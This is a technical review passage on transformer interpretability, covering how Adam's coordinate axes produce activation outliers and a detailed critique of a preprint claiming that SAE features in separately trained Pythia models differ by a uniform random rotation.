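SGD differs from Adam in more than its treatment of axes, so it might produce fewer outliers because it is slower or less adaptive. Kaul and colleagues separated these explanations with OrthoAdam, which rotates the gradient by a fixed random matrix, computes Adam's step in the rotated coordinates, and rotates the step back. It adapts as much as Adam does, but along different axes for every weight matrix. These are their results for a GPT-2 model with 130 million parameters. Lower perplexity means the model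 predicts text better.

| Optimizer | Normalization gains | Softmax | Perplexity | Kurtosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adam | One per coordinate | Modified | 26.6 | 230 |
| Adam | One in total | Modified | 26.6 | 140 |
| RMSProp | One in total | Modified | 27.4 | 71 |
| SGD with momentum (8 times longer) | One in total | Modified | 25.3 | 5.0 |
| SGD without momentum (8 times longer) | One in total | Modified | 33.4 | 3.2 |
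| OrthoAdam | One in total | Modified | 26.8 | 3.0 |
| OrthoAdam | One per coordinate | Modified | 26.7 | 381 |
| OrthoAdam | One in total | Ordinary | 27.3 | 323 |

With a single normalization gain and the modified softmax, changing only Adam's axes reduced the kurtosis from 140 to 3 and barely increased perplexity. This is strong evidence that Adam's axes cause outliers. In a larger model with 1.4 billion parameters, OrthoAdam and the modified softmax together also reduced the kurtosis after the first token, from 352 to 3.0.

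However, the last two rows show that Adam isn't the only cause. With one gain per coordinate, OrthoAdam has even more extreme outliers than Adam. Elhage and colleagues correctly found that outliers can form without these gains, but they tested this with Adam, whose axes are enough to produce outliers, so they couldn't tell whether the gains alone would be enough too.

The ordinary softmax makes each attention head's weights sum to 1, so a head has to attend to something even when no token is useful to it. Many heads attend to the first token, which every later token can attend to. The modified version adds 1 to the denominator, which lets a head attend to nothing. Kaul and colleagues describe the two problems, first-token attention and outliers, as unrelated. This is roughly right for GPT-2's later tokens, where OrthoAdam alone reduced kurtosis from 141 to 20. But the two causes evidently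 interact in a Llama-2 model of the same size, where the later tokens' kurtosis was 170 with OrthoAdam alone, 181 with the modified softmax alone, and 7 with both.

*Understanding and Minimising Outlier Features in Neural Network Training* (2024) found that kurtosis grew less with a lower learning rate and, in most cases, with an activation function closer to linear.

If Adam's per-coordinate updates are the main cause of outliers, training with Muon should avoid them, but *Advancing Model Refinement* (2026) found only small differences between the two optimizers. Compared with Adam, Muon gave lower activation kurtosis on four benchmarks, slightly higher kurtosis on two, and about the same on the other two. That paper is about distilling and compressing models, so the outliers may date from earlier training with Adam. A cleaner test would be to train a model from random weights with Muon,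 a single normalization gain and the modified softmax.

### Removing an outlier or spreading it out

*S2D* argues that extreme activations are mostly artifacts of the optimizer, partly because a rotation removes them without any loss in performance. But a rotation doesn't shrink the activation vector. An outlier of size 20 on one coordinate becomes a component of size 20 along a direction spread over many coordinates, and the rotated weights still use it. The rotation therefore shows that the model doesn't need the feature to lie on one coordinate, but not whether it needs the feature at all. OrthoAdam is better evidence that models don't need extreme values, because it trains a model without them that predicts text equally well.

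A direction can also be special without aligning with a coordinate axis. Guda measures the stream relative to the unembedding direction of the token that the model predicts. Rotating the whole model leaves every angle to that direction unchanged, so a direction can be privileged in this sense even if the coordinates are arbitrary. The prediction direction is 84 to 87 degrees from the main axes of variation, which Guda finds striking. But a random direction in 4,096 dimensions is typically about 89 degrees from any given axis, so the prediction direction may be closer to these axes than expected by chance.

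### One SAE and nine Pythia models

The points above concern special coordinates within one model. If training were fully equivariant to rotation and the starting weights had no preferred direction, every rotated copy of a training run would be as likely as the original, so the rotation between two independent runs would be uniformly random. Adam guarantees equivariance only to reordering the coordinates and, without LayerNorm, to flipping their signs, so two runs could in principle arrive at the same axes in a different order.

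In the preprint *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, independent researcher McCann (2026) claims that separately trained transformers differ by an essentially uniform random rotation. The main test uses nine Pythia-70m models trained from different seeds, each with a 512-coordinate stream. McCann compares seed 1 with each other seed $N$ by recording both models' activations on the same text and finding the orthogonal matrix $R$ that best aligns them, as in Procrustes distance. McCann then uses an SAE trained on seed 1 to reconstruct the activations of seed $N$, with and without this rotation. The score is explained variance, which is 1 for a perfect reconstruction and 0 for always guessing the average.

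| Measure at seven points in the stream | Without rotation | With rotation |
|---|---|---|
| Average explained variance | −2.11 to 0.75 | 0.85 to 0.99 |
| Average correlation of a feature's activations in the two models | 0.01 to 0.08 | 0.25 to 0.44 |
| Share of features with a correlation above 0.5 | 0% to 8% | 15% to 51% |

A negative explained variance means that the SAE reconstructs the activations less accurately than their average would. We should expect this when the SAE's input is in the wrong coordinates. If the SAE's output has the same variance as the activations but is uncorrelated with them, the explained variance is −1.

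McCann found the same pattern in a toy transformer with 104,448 parameters that tracks nested brackets. For independently trained copies, explained variance was between −1.53 and −0.58 without the rotation and between 0.965 and 0.987 with it. There is therefore good evidence at both model sizes that raw coordinates don't transfer between seeds, but this evidence isn't enough to establish that SAE features are universal up to a rotation.

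#### Good reconstruction without shared features

Explained variance compares the SAE's output with its input, so it doesn't measure whether that input resembles what seed 1 would have produced for the same token. If we shuffled seed 1's activations among tokens, the SAE would reconstruct them exactly as well as before. A high score after rotation therefore shows that seed $N$'s activations lie in a region that the SAE can reconstruct well, which is a much weaker result than showing that the two seeds share features.

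McCann's own baseline suggests that explained variance may be weak evidence about features. On the toy model, the SAE reconstructed Gaussian noise with the same mean and covariance as the real activations, and explained variance was 0.94 to 0.98. For real activations from other seeds, it was 0.976 to 0.990 after rotation in the main group of toy models, which shared their input and output weights. Most of the recovery could therefore come from matching the covariances. To check this on Pythia, we could rotate each seed's principal components onto those of seed 1 in order of variance, without using the text to align them. If the SAE reconstructed those activations almost as well, we could learn very little about features from explained variance.

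The activation correlations are better evidence, because a high correlation requires a feature to respond to the same tokens in both models. They rise substantially with the rotation, so part of what the features detect is shared across seeds. But they still average only 0.25 to 0.44, which leaves a large difference, and at some points in the stream only 15% of features have a correlation above 0.5. McCann describes the remaining mismatch as small and second-order, which is hard to reconcile with these numbers.

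McCann's scores aren't directly comparable with Wang and colleagues' average of 0.76 between two Pythia-160M seeds. Wang and colleagues use a separate SAE for each model and match each feature with its best partner in the other. McCann uses one SAE and follows the same feature in both models, so selection can't raise the score, but any error in the rotation lowers it.

### Is the rotation uniformly random?

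In a blog post about the preprint *Features of SAEs are universal*, McCann asks for particular scrutiny of the uniform-rotation claim, which relies on three comparisons with random rotations.

The distance between $R$ and the identity matrix $I$ averages 31.99, against a prediction of $\sqrt{2 \times 512} = 32$. For any orthogonal matrix,

$$\lVert R - I \rVert_F^2 = 2 \times 512 - 2\operatorname{tr} R,$$

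so this test measures only the trace, the sum of the diagonal entries. The numbering of the coordinates in seed $N$ is arbitrary, and if we renumber them at random, the trace of any fixed orthogonal matrix averages somewhere between −1 and 1 and typically varies by about 1. A distance close to 32 is therefore almost guaranteed. If the two models had exactly the same axes in a different order, $R$ would be a random permutation, with an average of one entry on its diagonal and a distance of about 31.97.

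The distance isn't sufficient, so McCann also compares the eigenvalues of $R$ with those of random rotations. The eigenvalues of an orthogonal matrix lie on a circle, and for a random rotation they are spread almost evenly around it. A Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions, found no difference, with gaps of 0.007 to 0.010 for individual pairs and p-values of about 1.

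This test can't distinguish a random rotation from a random permutation either. A cycle of length $\ell$ in a permutation contributes $\ell$ evenly spaced eigenvalues, so each cycle adds at most 1/512 to the gap from a uniform distribution. A random permutation of 512 coordinates has about seven cycles on average, which limits the gap to about 0.013. When comparing 512 eigenvalues with 5,120, the test needs a gap of about 0.063 to detect a difference at the 5% level. The p-values close to 1 in all 56 comparisons also suggest that the samples aren't independent, since independent samples should give a range of p-values. Eigenvalues repel one another, so they are spread more evenly than independent points.

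The match in the average cosine of the eigenvalue angles (0.0006 in both cases) adds no evidence, because the average cosine is the trace divided by 512, which the distance already measures. Its expected value for random rotations is exactly zero, so the simulated value of 0.0006 is sampling error from using only ten matrices.

#### The nearest permutation

The useful comparison is the third, in which the permutation closest to $R$ is at a distance of 29.6. If the models had the same axes in a different order, this distance would be 0. If half the axes also had the opposite sign, it would be about 22.6, since an ordinary permutation could match only the other half. So the streams clearly don't share all their axes.

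McCann says that a search over permutations would find a distance of exactly 29.6 for a random matrix, but a rough calculation gives a slightly larger distance. At this width, the largest entry in each column of a random rotation averages about 0.134, which puts the nearest permutation at a distance of 29.8 or more. A distance of 29.6 corresponds to an average entry of 0.144. If the search also allowed sign flips, the chance value would fall to about 29.7, which would remove most of the difference. If it didn't, the difference is about what we would see if ten of the 512 coordinates had an exact counterpart. Outlier coordinates would be natural candidates, but nobody has checked whether they are responsible.

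A more serious problem is that the data may determine only part of $R$. Where activations hardly vary, or where the two models have little in common, the Procrustes fit pairs up directions based on noise, so this part of $R$ looks random whatever the models have learned. McCann notes that the activations before the first block are extremely low-rank, meaning they vary along few directions. Yet the distance from the identity there is apparently about the same as everywhere else, since 80% of all the distances fall between 31.94 and 32.03.

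Suppose two models have the same axes in a different order, but only 50 directions contain enough common signal for the fit to find them. The correct permutation would then be $\sqrt{1024 - 100} = 30.4$ from $R$, farther than the nearest permutation we would find by chance. The search could therefore miss the correct permutation even if those 50 directions contained nearly all the variance.

One useful check would be to fit $R$ separately on two halves of the text and keep only the directions on which both fits agree. Another would be the rotation test that Khosla and Williams applied to convolutional networks, with absolute correlations because Adam permits sign flips. This test compares the coordinates' tuning curves directly, so it doesn't need to estimate $R$. Kapoor and colleagues' null result for the class token of vision transformers fits McCann's conclusion that the axes differ between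 seeds, but it doesn't show that the rotation between them is uniform.

### The decoder cosines don't fit

McCann also trained a separate SAE on each seed and compared the SAEs' decoder directions without any rotation. At intermediate layers, at least 99% of features had a partner with a cosine above 0.5, and the average best cosine was 0.91 to 0.93. McCann uses this to argue that decoder cosines can be high even when an SAE doesn't transfer.

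But if the frames differ by a random rotation, these cosines should be at the chance level. The SAEs have eight features per dimension, or 4,096, and the best of 4,096 random directions in 512 dimensions has an expected cosine of at most about 0.18. Learning the same features in randomly rotated frames therefore can't produce a cosine of 0.92 in raw coordinates. The preprint attributes the failed transfer to decoders that align while the encoders read from a rotated frame, but an SAE's encoder and decoder both work in the coordinates of the same model, so a rotation would turn them together.

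The cosines are also surprisingly high compared with results from a single model, where there is no rotation. Paulo and Belrose found that two SAEs on the same Pythia-160M layer shared only 42% of their features. Their criterion was stricter, though, and the type of SAE may matter too. McCann used ReLU SAEs with a penalty on the size of their activations, and EleutherAI cites earlier work in which this type was quite stable across seeds. But stability on one model wouldn't explain agreement between models with unrelated coordinates.

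The most likely explanation is that the SAEs started from the same random weights, although the preprint doesn't specify how they were initialized. If two SAEs start with the same decoder and training moves each direction only a little, in unrelated ways, the directions stay similar regardless of what the models have learned. A final cosine of 0.92 between two directions requires each to have a cosine of about 0.96 with their common starting point, a change of only 16 degrees. Such small changes could still make an SAE depend on its own model's coordinates, because thousands of features can move towards the same few high-variance directions.

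This is easy to test. If the SAEs shared starting weights, most matched features would have the same index in both dictionaries, as in two of Ghosh and colleagues' examples. Retraining the SAEs from different random weights should then lower the cosines to about chance level. If the cosines stayed high, that would be evidence against the claim that the frames differ by a random rotation.

McCann attributes the high-cosine result to earlier work and says that research on SAE universality relies almost entirely on decoder cosines. That isn't accurate. One of the cited papers, the study of Pythia and Gemma models described earlier, used rotation-invariant measures, and Wang and colleagues used activation correlations. A random rotation between the models wouldn't change any of these scores, so the failed transfer of a raw SAE isn't evidence against them.

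### Steering vectors and checkpoints

A steering vector is a direction that researchers add to the residual stream to change a model's behavior. McCann built three from one Pythia seed, for sentiment, names in a sentence and the size of numbers. Each vector was the difference between the average activations of two contrasting sets of sentences. Adding the same vectors to other seeds changed those models' output distributions 1.8 to 10 times as much as in the original seed, which McCann calls "inverted" transfer.

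The effect here is reported as Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is never negative and measures only how much a distribution has changed. A large value can't show that sentiment moved the opposite way, because it is equally consistent with a vector that has no particular meaning in the new model and simply disrupts it. According to the abstract, the fitted rotation transfers steering vectors between models, but the Pythia experiment tests only unrotated vectors, and *Features of SAEs are universal* still lists as a prediction that rotating them would help.

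Coordinates also change during a single training run. McCann compared layer 3 of Pythia-70m at steps 3,000 and 143,000 and found that an SAE trained on one checkpoint failed on the other, with an explained variance of −0.86. A rotation raised this to 0.73, compared with 0.91 for the SAE on its own checkpoint. McCann calls this a single data point that needs more study.

The fitted rotation was at a distance of 16.81 from the identity. Almost all rotations in 512 dimensions are at a distance of about 32, so only a vanishingly small fraction are as close as 16.81, not about half, as McCann claims. The numbering of the coordinates stays fixed within one run, so the trace is meaningful here. It is about 371, an average of 0.72 per diagonal entry. Each coordinate at step 3,000 therefore still resembled the same coordinate 140,000 steps later, and far more than it resembled any coordinate of another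 seed.
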